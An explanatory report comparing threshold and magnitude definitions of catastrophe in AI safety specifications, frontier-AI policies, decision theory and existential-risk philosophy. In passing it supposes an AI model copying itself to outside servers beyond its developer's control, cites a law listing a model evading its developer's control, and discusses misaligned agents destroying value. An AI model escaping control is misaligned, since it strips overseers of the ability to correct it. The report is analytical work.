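# Threshold and magnitude definitions of catastrophe in AI safety specifications

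## Two ways to say what counts as a catastrophe

A safety specification for an artificial intelligence (AI) system defines which effects of the system are acceptable. It may be a formula that a computer can check or a passage in a statute or company policy. If the system could do very great harm, the specification's writers must decide which outcomes count as catastrophic, and there are two basic ways to do this. They can set a threshold, such as 50 deaths or damage to a reactor core, and treat everything at least that bad as a catastrophe. Or they can estimate how bad each outcome would be and give worse outcomes more weight. The two methods can rank the same systems differently.

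### Formal and written specifications

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most exact account of what a specification does. It is a position paper on AI systems that would come with a quantitative guarantee of safety instead of test results alone. Such a guarantee needs three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that uses the other two to produce evidence, at best a proof, that the system meets the specification, though this evidence is only as reliable as the world model.

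One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecular sequences to disease. The specification requires the machine to refuse sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens or toxins, and to accept the useful ones. The verification step checks that each sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. Without the world model, the specification could only cover inputs and outputs ("never make this sequence"), not whether people fall ill.

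In the formal version, a policy π is the rule the AI system uses to pick its actions, based on everything it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modeller may not know which distribution is right. The specification ψ assigns every pair of policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in some permissible range.

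This leaves open what ψ measures. It could be the probability of killing 50 people or more, with a permissible range of perhaps zero to one in a million. It could also be average harm, rescaled to fit between 0 and 1, though Dalrymple and colleagues exclude measures of harm with no upper limit because they want a specification that a system can satisfy completely. They would like the numbers to come from collective deliberation, which might result, for example, in a limit on the yearly frequency of adverse events of each size.

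Engineers routinely write formal specifications for narrow machines, for instance to keep a robot from colliding with things. General-purpose AI is much harder to specify formally, because whether a chatbot's advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases of harm. So the specifications that govern the most capable models are mostly in ordinary language. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the safety policies of the forum's members, which at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with such a policy.

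The three components have rough counterparts in these documents. A company's threat model, which maps the routes from an AI model to a severe outcome, corresponds to the world model. Capability tests and safeguard reviews correspond to the verifier, but they give much weaker assurance than a proof. The specification is the passage that defines what must not happen.

### Harm, threshold and expected loss

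Let L be the harm of an outcome and t the severity threshold, both in the same unit, say deaths. Under a threshold definition, an outcome is catastrophic exactly when L ≥ t. Nobody knows in advance which outcome will occur, so the quantity to control is the exceedance probability, P(L ≥ t). A magnitude definition uses L itself, most simply through the expected loss E[L], which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm times its probability.

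The two quantities are closer relatives than they look. P(L ≥ t) is also an average over all outcomes, but of a score that is 0 below the line and 1 at or above it. And if L counts whole deaths, then

E[L] = P(L ≥ 1) + P(L ≥ 2) + P(L ≥ 3) + …

Someone could therefore work out the expected loss from the exceedance probabilities at every possible threshold, but not from the probability at a single threshold.

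Both calculations require a more precise definition of L. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe the choices involved in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. One is the period over which to count harm; aviation regulators count per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. Another is which harms to attribute to the AI model. At a minimum, the harm should be one that would not have happened without the model, and a regulator might also want to exclude indirect effects, such as harm to workers whom AI displaces. Where AI adds to an existing danger, as with cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase. Dalrymple and colleagues face the same issue in their proposed formal definition of harm, which requires someone to specify a default outcome. Under this definition, an event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than the default, when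 a different event would have brought about a better one.

Suppose all of that is settled, L is the number of deaths an AI system causes in a year, and t = 50. Take three imaginary systems. System A has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 60 people and otherwise kills nobody. System B has the same chance of killing 6 million. System C kills 40 people every year.

| System | P(L ≥ 50) in a year | E[L], deaths per year |
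|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 0.006 |
| B | 1 in 10,000 | 600 |
| C | 0 | 40 |

A and B are equal under the threshold test, although B's accident is 100,000 times larger. C passes with a perfect score. B's expected loss is 100,000 times A's, and C's is more than 6,000 times A's, so ranking by expected loss separates A from B and reverses the order of A and C.

The threshold results depend heavily on the value of t. Lowering t to 40 means C causes a catastrophe every year instead of never, while the results for A and B stay the same. Raising it to 61 means A no longer causes catastrophes. Neither change affects the expected losses. The threshold results also depend on the period. Over two years C kills 80 people, which exceeds t if t applies to the total. If t applies to single incidents, and C's victims die in forty separate accidents, C stays far below it. Expected loss doubles when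 the period doubles.

A magnitude definition does not fix the ranking either, because expected loss is only one way to use L. Another is expected shortfall, the average harm within a stated worst fraction of outcomes. Over the worst 0.01% of years, that average is 60 deaths for A, 6 million for B and 40 for C. C looks safest, as it did under the threshold test, but B is again far worse than A.

Theorists of misaligned AI use both kinds of definition, and some use both. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy set a safety threshold on the average value an AI agent achieves and treat any performance below it as catastrophic. Their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), adds a notion of degree, because a robot that knocks over a vase makes things worse but hardly causes a catastrophe.

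### Limits on likelihood, ability and computing power

In AI policy, "threshold" can mean several things besides a level of harm. A severity threshold such as t = 50 marks where catastrophe begins but doesn't limit its probability. A risk threshold adds that limit. For instance, it might require that P(L ≥ 50) stay below one in a million per year. Systems A and B would both exceed this limit by a factor of 100, and C would meet it. US aviation has a similar limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, which should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues also count a limit on expected harm as a risk threshold. If the maximum were one expected death per year, A would pass, and B and C would fail.

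A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards. Its definition does not include L. In September 2026 OpenAI decided that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A model can have that ability and harm nobody. Crossing the threshold obliges the company to add safeguards. Whether the model is then safe enough to release is a separate question, for which the Frontier Model Forum uses the term "acceptable deployment threshold".

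A training-compute threshold is an even less direct measure of harm. It sets a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, such as the 10²⁵ above which the European Union's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. Regulators like it because it is easy to measure. But as Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, small models can have dangerous abilities and large ones can be harmless. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study.

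They also describe how the other limits should fit together. A company or regulator first chooses a risk threshold, which already includes a level of severity. Analysts then build a risk model, a map of how particular abilities could lead to harm. They use it to estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold, and that level becomes the capability threshold. In day-to-day decisions the company relies mainly on the capability threshold, because tests of ability are much more reliable than estimates of risk.

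Koessler and colleagues found that in 2024 companies mostly left out likelihood when setting capability thresholds. They based the thresholds on which abilities could lead to large-scale harm. This approach still requires some idea of how much harm counts as "large-scale", even if the document doesn't state it. California's law makes the dependence explicit by requiring developers to define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk" and including a casualty figure in its definition of that phrase.

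### Numbers and named events

A severity threshold can be a figure, such as 50 deaths, or a reference event, which is a concrete kind of event that people can recognise when it happens. Koessler and colleagues give a successful cyberattack and the acquisition of a biological weapon as examples of reference events. If R is the set of outcomes in which the event occurs, the quantity to control is P(R) instead of P(L ≥ t). Both are threshold definitions because they sort outcomes into two classes without ranking the outcomes within either class. Using a figure requires someone to estimate how many people would die, while using a reference event requires a description clear enough that observers would agree on whether it had occurred.

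The likelihood of a reference event is usually easier to estimate than the likelihood of a given number of deaths, because the event comes earlier in the chain of causes. But Koessler and colleagues say it is harder to decide what likelihood is acceptable, because the event is only potentially harmful. A group that acquires a biological weapon might never use it, or might kill a million people with it, and the limit on P(R) has to account for both possibilities.

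Meta built its policy around named outcomes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy as starting from a set of catastrophic outcomes, identifying the causal pathways that could produce them, and setting limits by how far a model would uniquely enable one of the resulting threat scenarios. Each outcome must have "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". This criterion includes no figure, so careful readers could disagree about which outcomes qualify. Once the list exists, though, assessors can work from its scenarios without estimating a death toll for each model.

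A numerical threshold and a list of events can also give different results for the same case. Suppose a model copies itself to outside servers, beyond its developer's control, and is shut down a week later with nobody hurt. If loss of control is on the list, R has occurred while L = 0. Now suppose an AI controller at a chemical plant malfunctions in an ordinary way and kills 60 people. L is above 50, but a list of weapons, cyberattacks and escapes does not include the malfunction. California's legislators required both conditions, defining a catastrophic risk as one that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model evading the control of its developer or user. System A's 60 deaths would meet the first condition, but they would meet the second only if they resulted from a listed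 kind of incident.

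## What philosophers and decision theorists mean by catastrophe

*Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson's survey of the philosophical literature, uses two cases from Austria to test three definitions of catastrophe, which come from the philosopher Martin Peterson, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, and the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. The first case is the train accident at Kaprun, which killed 155 people, more than any other traffic accident in Austria's history. The country observed two days of national mourning, and the regional governor called the accident a catastrophe. The second case is the 552 deaths from road accidents in Austria in a single year. Few people would call those deaths a catastrophe, and the yearly total had been falling, which looked like good news.

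### Peterson's utility threshold

Peterson starts from a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable some person or group finds it. Write uᵢ(o) for the utility of outcome o to agent i. For each utility function there is some value n such that

o is catastrophic for i exactly when uᵢ(o) ≤ n.

If utility is just the number of deaths with a minus sign in front, this is the condition L ≥ t again, with n = −t. But utility can include anything the agent cares about, and whether an outcome is a catastrophe depends on the agent. A toddler's death is a catastrophe for the parents but usually not for their country. Kaprun was a catastrophe for Austria but not for the world, while the Spanish flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people, was a global one. Stefánsson notes that where nobody has a numerical measure of utility, a threshold outcome can replace n. An outcome is then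 a catastrophe if it is at least as bad as some agreed example, which serves as a reference event.

An Austrian social planner could set n so that 155 deaths in one train accident count as a catastrophe and a single car crash does not. The definition doesn't specify whether 155 deaths from a hundred road accidents over four months are one outcome or many. If the government raises the speed limit and 155 more people die as a result, it is natural to treat the deaths as one outcome of that decision, and together they may be a catastrophe even though no single death is. If no common policy lies behind the accidents, it is more natural to count them as a hundred outcomes, none of them catastrophic.

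An AI model that millions of people use might kill people one at a time in different cities, but every death would trace back to the same decision to release the model. In this respect, the deaths would be more like those that result from the choice of a speed limit than like ordinary traffic deaths. That is a reason to add them together, although a law that counts only harm from a "single incident" would treat them separately.

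### Keeney's concentrated deaths

Keeney's definition compares risks and leaves single outcomes unclassified. Let (p, k) be a risk that kills k people with probability p. Then

(p, k) is more catastrophic than (p′, k′) if pk = p′k′ and k > k′.

If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one that would kill more people but is less likely to happen is more catastrophic. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death.

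Stefánsson applies this to Austria using simpler, made-up numbers. In this example, exactly one person dies on the roads each day, and each day there is a 1 in 155 chance of a train accident that kills exactly 155. Both risks average one death a day, and the definition counts the train risk as more catastrophic. With real figures, the definition would usually give no answer because the averages would differ. Matching 552 road deaths would take about three and a half rail accidents the size of Kaprun every year. The definition also cannot rank systems A, B and C from the previous section, because their expected losses all differ. Keeney deliberately accepted this limit to separate people's attitude to concentrated deaths from their attitude to the number of deaths.

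This kind of catastrophe aversion fits within standard decision theory. Suppose the harm of k deaths in one event is k² instead of k. The expected harm per day is then 1 from the roads and 155²/155 = 155 from the trains. Someone who measures harm by k alone is indifferent between them. In this report's terms, Keeney's definition is a magnitude definition, and the disagreement is about how fast harm grows with the number of deaths in one event.

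Harm might grow faster than the number of deaths because some losses make others worse. In one of Stefánsson's examples, Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village that would struggle to attract new ones. Under one policy, exactly one of them dies, with equal chances for each. Under another, either both die or neither does, again with equal chances. Both policies have the same expected number of deaths, but only the second could leave the village without a doctor, and it is more catastrophic by Keeney's definition. Its outcomes are also more equal, since Ann and Bob share the same fate, so avoiding catastrophe can conflict with equality.

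Rheinberger and Treich, in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as a preference for a narrower spread of losses with the same average. They reviewed studies of how people respond to social risks and found more evidence against this aversion than for it, so it is unclear whether most people dislike concentrated losses. A society could still have good reasons to be more averse to such losses than its members are.

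The more serious difficulty for AI is that Keeney's comparison needs an exact probability, p, and Stefánsson points out that nobody has one for artificial intelligence or geoengineering. The definition therefore can't classify some of the risks that people most often call catastrophic.

### Posner's discontinuity

Posner defines a catastrophe as an event that would cause harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous with the flow of events" before it. Kaprun arguably meets this definition. A single car crash doesn't, and neither do a few months of car crashes, because such deaths are part of the normal flow of events. The definition therefore fits ordinary usage in the Austrian cases, and applying it doesn't require first deciding whether the road deaths count as one outcome or many.

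Defining catastrophe as harm that seems discontinuous with the flow of events excludes large, slow harms. If climate change gradually and permanently reduced the number of people the Earth could support, the harm would be enormous but never sudden. If an AI system caused a steady number of deaths every week, those deaths would also soon become part of the flow of events. And because the harm only has to "seem" discontinuous, two observers can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a case is a catastrophe.

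Neither of the other definitions requires a jump. Under Peterson's definition, an outcome with a utility of exactly n stops being a catastrophe if it improves even slightly. Stefánsson thinks that a real discontinuity between catastrophes and other outcomes might justify a special decision rule for catastrophes, since the standard rule doesn't allow for such a discontinuity.

### Why expected utility has no use for the line

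The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. If option A leads to outcome oⱼ with probability pⱼ, its expected utility is

EU(A) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₘu(oₘ).

The expected utility formula doesn't include the threshold n. Suppose n is −100. Option X has a 1% chance of an outcome worth −101, and option Y has a 2% chance of one worth −99. Otherwise both lead to 0. Only X can end in catastrophe, but its expected utility is −1.01 and Y's is −1.98, so someone who maximises expected utility picks X. The formula treats the outcome at −101 as 2 units worse than the one at −99, with no extra penalty for crossing the threshold.

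The threshold affects expected utility only if it is built into the utilities, with −1 for every catastrophic outcome and 0 for everything else. Maximising expected utility then means minimising the probability of exceeding the threshold, which is the same for systems A and B.

Some people find expected utility theory too permissive about catastrophes. It implies that a project that would raise world GDP by 0.1% is worthwhile if its risk of causing human extinction is small enough. Stefánsson answers that people accept similar trade-offs in their own lives, for instance when they cross a road to pick up a $10 bill despite a small chance of being run over. The theory also implies that cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 51% to 50% is worth exactly as much as cutting it from 1% to zero, which he thinks is open to doubt.

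In *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, Ayres and Sandilya (1986) raise a more practical objection to expected utility. The rule limits how much it is worth giving up to prevent a catastrophe, and that limit shrinks in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. Policymakers who follow the rule may therefore fail to prevent catastrophes they could have avoided at relatively low cost. The objection will persuade only people who already think that protection can be worth more than its expected benefit.

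Another response is to change the axioms, the basic assumptions about rational preference from which theorists derive the rule. *An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (Chichilnisky, 2000) proposed axioms that require sensitivity to both likely and unlikely events. The decision rules that satisfy them are weighted averages of expected utility and a term that reflects the desire to avoid improbable catastrophes. These rules still account for the size of ordinary gains and losses, but they give rare disasters more weight than their probability alone would.

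### Peterson's impossibility results

According to Stefánsson, Peterson proved in *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion* (2002) that aversion to catastrophe, with catastrophe defined by a utility threshold, violates principles strictly weaker than those of expected utility theory. A defender of thresholds therefore has to reject at least one of these weaker principles, not just expected utility theory.

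Peterson's 2006 theorems concern the precautionary principle, which roughly tells people to guard against a possible catastrophe even before the science is settled. The theorems require comparisons of likelihood but not exact probabilities. Peterson calls outcomes worse than a certain cut-off "fatal".

In the first theorem, the precautionary rule is to prefer the act that is less likely to have a fatal outcome, and to be indifferent if the likelihoods are equal. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proved that a version of this rule conflicts with just one other condition, that making a bad outcome less likely is an improvement, everything else being equal. Peterson had needed further assumptions to prove a conflict.

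An example with a cut-off of 50 deaths shows the conflict. One act has a 2 in 10,000 chance of killing 6 million people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 60. A second act has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 6 million and a 2 in 10,000 chance of killing 60. Each act has a 3 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the cut-off, so the rule requires indifference between them, yet the second is plainly better. Stewart allows that a supporter of precaution might repair the rule by dropping the demand for indifference and letting other considerations break ties.

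The second theorem is harder to escape, because its precautionary rule is weaker. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four premises that Peterson proved inconsistent:

- **Precaution.** If one act is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other. This applies only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough.
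- **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, do not prefer the other.
- **Total order.** Preferences cover every pair of acts and form a consistent ranking. In particular, anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z, a property called transitivity.
- **Archimedes.** If a non-fatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better non-fatal one, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for it exactly.

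A defender of thresholds should reject the last premise, Archimedes. Boyer-Kassem argues that it is not part of standard decision theory, that Peterson introduced it for this theorem, and that it contradicts the reason for separating fatal outcomes from the rest. Archimedes requires a rate of exchange between the two groups, but people who separate them typically have in mind deaths, extinctions and nuclear accidents, and think that even enormous benefits cannot compensate for these.

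But rejecting it altogether leads to an extreme position. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, observes that most people support AI research even when they know of its catastrophic risks, because they expect fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses. He also proves a stronger version of the theorem that doesn't need dominance and replaces exact compensation with the weaker claim that greater chances of ordinary benefits can make up for at least some increase in the likelihood of catastrophe.

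Someone who thinks ordinary benefits can make up for small increases in the chance of catastrophe has to give up either the precautionary rule or transitivity. Suppose a difference of one percentage point in that chance is enough to trigger the rule, and we change a policy ten times, each time adding 0.1 points to the chance of catastrophe and enough ordinary benefit to make up for it. Each policy is at least as good as the one before, so by transitivity the last is at least as good as the first. But the last is one point more likely to end in catastrophe, so the rule requires preferring the first.

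Stefánsson also considers a rule, similar to the risk thresholds in AI policy, that ignores catastrophic risk below a certain likelihood. The rule preserves transitivity but violates another condition, that the ranking of options within each separate area should carry over to the overall ranking. A regulator using the rule therefore can't safely judge policies or products one at a time. Each chemical in a set may carry a risk small enough to ignore even though the combined risk is too large to ignore. Likewise, if a thousand AI models each had an independent chance of just under one in a million of causing a catastrophe this year, every model would pass a limit of one in a million, but the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe would be nearly one in a thousand.

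Stefánsson's results show that anyone who uses a threshold must either rule out all trade-offs across it or assess every source of risk together. They don't show that thresholds are irrational. Stefánsson accepts that the results can also serve as a list of principles that supporters of precaution have to reject, and at least one prominent supporter, Daniel Steel, reads them that way.

### Existential catastrophe

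At the largest scale, the debate is about which events would ruin humanity's whole future. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys the candidate definitions. The simplest uses human extinction as a reference event, which is too broad because humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, and its replacement by equally intelligent and sentient successors need not be a disaster. Greaves's improved version uses the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

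Applying this definition doesn't require measuring value, but it is too narrow. It leaves out outcomes that analysts worry about as much as extinction. For example, a nuclear war could leave a small population at subsistence level forever, or a totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Philosophers also disagree about how bad extinction would be, which depends in part on whether it is a loss when people who could have lived never exist.

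Greaves therefore keeps extinction as a benchmark, assuming that it would be enormously bad. A catastrophe is existential if it is about as bad as extinction or worse. On one such definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, measured as the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

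Under this definition, nobody can be sure at the time whether an event is an existential catastrophe. A dictatorship that looks permanent might collapse after ten years. Events that look harmless can also qualify. Helping a stranger across the road would count if it changed which people were later born and one of them became a world dictator a century from now. Greaves finds this a little strange but not clearly wrong, since nobody could have predicted the outcome and the possibility gives no reason to stop helping.

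Using expected value avoids both problems. Let V be the value of the world, C the event in question, X immediate and painless extinction, and α a large fraction such as 0.9. In the first version of this approach, C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α(E[V] − E[V | X]).

The left side is how much expected value drops when we learn that C occurs, and the right side is the chosen fraction of the drop when we learn that extinction occurs.

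Greaves gives the example of a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the expected value of the future is 100 before the takeover, 5 under permanent dictatorship and 0 after extinction, and that a successful revolt would restore it to 100. After the takeover, the expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or about 6. The loss of 94 exceeds the threshold of 90, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe even though escape remains possible.

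Under this formula, bad news can count as a catastrophe, a flaw the example doesn't show. If the dictatorship is already permanent but only its inner circle knows, the public's later discovery of this lowers the public's estimate of the future's expected value. The discovery therefore passes the test, even though the takeover did the damage. Greaves prefers to replace E[V | C] with the expected value of the world if C were to happen, counting only what C would cause and not what it would be evidence for. Discovering a permanent dictatorship doesn't make it permanent, so the discovery no longer counts as a catastrophe.

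Most of the literature instead refers to the loss of humanity's "potential". The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and Nick Bostrom's older definition is similar. Greaves argues that this works only if potential means expected value. If it meant the best future still possible, the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape would destroy almost none of it, because that future would still be possible. If it meant the expected value assuming humanity acts as well as it can, the definition would leave out many of the cases that worry people most, which are disasters because humanity is not expected to act well.

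Definitions based on expected value also include some unwanted cases. A sadist might create an astronomical number of people in this century, torture them all, and die, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss would match that of extinction. Greaves suggests adding a requirement of permanence for anyone who wants to exclude this case, though this makes the definition less general. The resulting definitions combine the two approaches to catastrophe, since applying them requires estimating how much value an event would destroy and then comparing the estimate with a cut-off, α.

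### The sharp boundary

Any such cut-off is open to the objection that it is arbitrary. Greaves concedes that the value of α is "somewhat vague or arbitrary" and thinks it should be, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. She suggests 90% but finds 50% reasonable too, so an event that destroyed 70% of the future's expected value would count as an existential catastrophe under the second threshold but not the first. Peterson, as quoted by Boyer-Kassem, similarly says that the boundary of fatal outcomes need not be sharp and that some outcomes may be neither fatal nor non-fatal, but that from a formal point of view "fatal" just denotes a cut-off point. Stewart adds that being able to draw such a line at all requires strong assumptions about how well people can measure outcomes.

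A vague concept of catastrophe is enough for discussion, but not for a rule used to approve or reject AI systems. Suppose a regulator declares that 60 deaths are a catastrophe, fewer than 40 are not, and anything between is unclear. A system that kills 40 people every year then falls in the unclear range. The regulator can reject it, which puts a sharp line at 40, or approve it, which puts the line somewhere higher. Judging case by case only postpones the choice, because each decision fixes part of the boundary. This is a good reason to have a line, but it doesn't support any particular figure.

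It also does not fully answer the objection, because a sharp line gives small differences a large effect. If the threshold is 50 deaths, a possible accident estimated to kill 49 people does not count as a catastrophe. If new evidence raises the estimate to 50, the probability of catastrophe rises by the accident's entire probability. A limit on expected loss is also a sharp number, but the same evidence would raise the expected loss only by one death times the accident's probability.

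## Defining catastrophe by comparison with a world without the agent

Greaves's definition measures an event's damage as a fraction of the loss from extinction. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (November 2026), Marklund and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI agents, but with different reference points. They compare the future an agent brings about with two others: the one people would have had if nobody had deployed the agent, and one unrelated to what people want. The further the agent's performance falls from the first towards the second, the more catastrophic it is.

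They work in a standard model from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which systems learn to act by trial and reward. At every step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and fixed probabilities determine the next state. A reward function r* gives each state a number for how much the agent's designer likes it. A course of events that passes through the states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on has the return

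r*(s₁) + γr*(s₂) + γ²r*(s₃) + …

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The agent's performance, V, is its expected return. The model also has a separate set of probabilities for how the world changes if nobody deploys the agent.

The expectation is taken over chance, any uncertainty the designer has about how the world works, and the designer's uncertainty about r*. Marklund and colleagues assume that designers could in principle write their preferences down as a program, but that this takes time. Until they have done it, they are unsure which program it will be, so r* is a random variable. V also averages over all the agents that the design process might produce, so it measures how good the process is before anyone knows how the agent turned out.

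These probabilities are the designer's or a third party's, not the agent's. The agent's beliefs are part of the design being evaluated, so using them to score the agent would be circular.

### Best case and worst case

Most theoretical work measures performance against best-case value, the expected return of an agent that knows exactly how the world works and what the designer wants. An agent that falls far short of this may still do very well. If it cured half of all cancers when the best-case agent would have cured them all, we would not call the difference a harm.

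Worst-case value is what an agent achieves if it knows what people want and pursues the opposite. Marklund and colleagues reject it as the standard for catastrophe because the usual worry about misaligned AI is that it will cause a catastrophe while pursuing something else. They compare this to people cutting down a rainforest without intending to harm the animals. The result is a catastrophe for the animals, but it is much better for them than deliberate torture, so it would not count as a catastrophe if only the worst case did. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) reserve the word for worst-case performance, though they also define partial catastrophes.

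Some papers report where performance falls between the worst and best cases. The worst case can be so bad that the other outcomes all get nearly the same score. Suppose the best case is worth 100, the world without the agent 50, a ruined world 0 and the worst case −1,000,000. The difference between the world without the agent and a ruined world is then only 0.005% of the scale.

### Baseline and orthogonal value

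The baseline value, V∅, is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. It starts from the state of the world when the agent becomes available and includes whatever people go on to do without it. An agent that scores below V∅ makes things worse, so every catastrophe must lie below V∅. A robot that knocks over a vase also scores below V∅, so Marklund and colleagues need a second reference value to separate minor harm from catastrophe.

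Orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected return of a course of events sampled independently of r* from the simplest distribution, meaning the one whose probabilities can be computed by the shortest program. For programs written in Python, one very simple distribution makes every state equally likely at every step, and another leaves the world permanently in a single state that is easy to describe.

The real world suits human preferences partly because people have long arranged it to suit themselves and will continue to do so. Evolution has also fitted people's preferences to the world. For example, they want oxygen, which their planet has. A course of events orthogonal to human preferences lacks this fit.

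For any η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅.

When V∅ is greater than V⊥, this is the same as

(V∅ − V) / (V∅ − V⊥) ≥ η.

The left side is the share of the gap that the agent loses. The robot with the vase loses a tiny share, while an agent that undid everything people had built would lose all of it. The definition leaves η open, so anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer has to pick a value, just as users of Greaves's definition have to pick α.

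Because the scale ends at 1, an agent that leaves a lifeless desert and an agent that fills the world with torture chambers could both be 1-catastrophic, although the second might be far worse. The failure to rank such outcomes matters little if the concern is an AI that is indifferent to people, but it is a real gap if the concern includes people who use AI to hurt others on purpose, because outcomes near the worst case then become important.

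### The gridworld

Marklund and colleagues calculate both values for a small artificial world, a grid of 48 by 48 cells in which the state is a position on the grid. The edges wrap around, so a step off the left side leads to the right side. One randomly placed cell, S⁺, is the one the designer would most like to reach, and another, S⁻, is the one to avoid. The reward in cell s is

r*(s) = exp(−d(S⁺, s)² / 2σ²) − exp(−d(S⁻, s)² / 2σ²),

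where d is the distance in steps and σ is 5. If the two special cells are far apart, the reward is close to 1 at S⁺, close to −1 at S⁻ and close to 0 in most of the grid.

A path chosen without any information about the two cells is as likely to pass near one as near the other. Its expected reward is 0 at every step, so V⊥ = 0 whichever path is simplest.

The baseline is better than that because people have already been moving the state toward S⁺. The model draws a maximum distance from S⁺, about ten steps on average, and then samples the starting cell at random from the cells within that distance. If nobody deploys the agent, people move the state one cell closer to S⁺ with probability 0.8 at each time step. With γ = 0.9, staying in the starting cell forever is worth about 4.1 on average, and the expected improvement adds about 3.7. So V∅ ≈ 7.8, out of a conceivable maximum of just under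 10.

With η = 0.5, the threshold is therefore 3.9. With η = 0.1 it is about 7.0.

An agent that froze the world in its starting state would score 4.1. It would lose 47% of the gap and fall just short of being 0.5-catastrophic, even though it broke nothing that already existed. The whole loss is progress that people would have made without the agent. If the reference point were the starting state, the same agent would have done no harm.

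Marklund and colleagues admit that nobody would intuitively call a fall from 7.8 to 0 on this grid a catastrophe. The formula measures the share of value an agent destroys, and how serious that loss is depends on what the model contains. If the model contains only one room, and a vase in it is the only thing anyone values, a robot that breaks the vase could destroy all of the value.

### Minecraft and short programs

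They use Minecraft, a computer game in which players gather materials and build with blocks, to show that the same drop can be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. Their version has a billion cells, each of which holds one of 440 types of block or empty space. A human player has spent a long time building towards an ideal city, and the designer can add an AI player to help. There is also a city the designer would hate. For example, a designer with a phobia of spiders might prefer no city to one in which every building looks like a giant spider.

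The program for "every arrangement is equally likely" only has to divide 1 by the number of arrangements, which takes 12 symbols in Python, not counting the standard opening and closing that all such programs share. The result is a billion random blocks at every step. The streets and parks are gone, but there are almost certainly no spider buildings. V⊥ is therefore far below V∅ and far above the worst case, which is about where one would expect a powerful and indifferent agent to leave things.

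V⊥ depends on the simplest distribution, and an even simpler one might exist, so the argument has to cover every program of 12 symbols or fewer. Marklund and colleagues argue informally that no such program could make a good city likely, because it would have to describe some of the features that make a city good, and 12 symbols are too few to do that. The same argument applies to the spider city.

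They also prove a general limit. Let C(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs the state x, C(p) the length of the shortest program for the distribution p, and A the number of symbols in the programming language. Then

p(x) ≤ A^−(C(x) − C(p) − 2 log C(p) − c),

where the logarithm is to base A and c is a constant that depends on the language. Each extra symbol needed to describe a state divides the upper limit on its probability by A. A simple distribution therefore can't concentrate on a very complicated state.

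But the programming language determines which states are complicated. Someone could invent a language in which the shortest program outputs the best possible city, and then V⊥ could be higher than V∅. Marklund and colleagues call such languages pathological and expect all the common ones to agree with Python. They leave open why short programs in ordinary languages should describe bad worlds.

The choice of variables can cause the same problem even when the description language is ordinary. Suppose a model describes the world by the percentage of people in each country who have enough to eat. "100 everywhere" is about as short as a description can be, and it describes a wonderful outcome. The Minecraft argument works because the model describes the world block by block, so specifying anything valuable takes many symbols. That may not be true of the much coarser models that analysts can run.

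### What an average can hide

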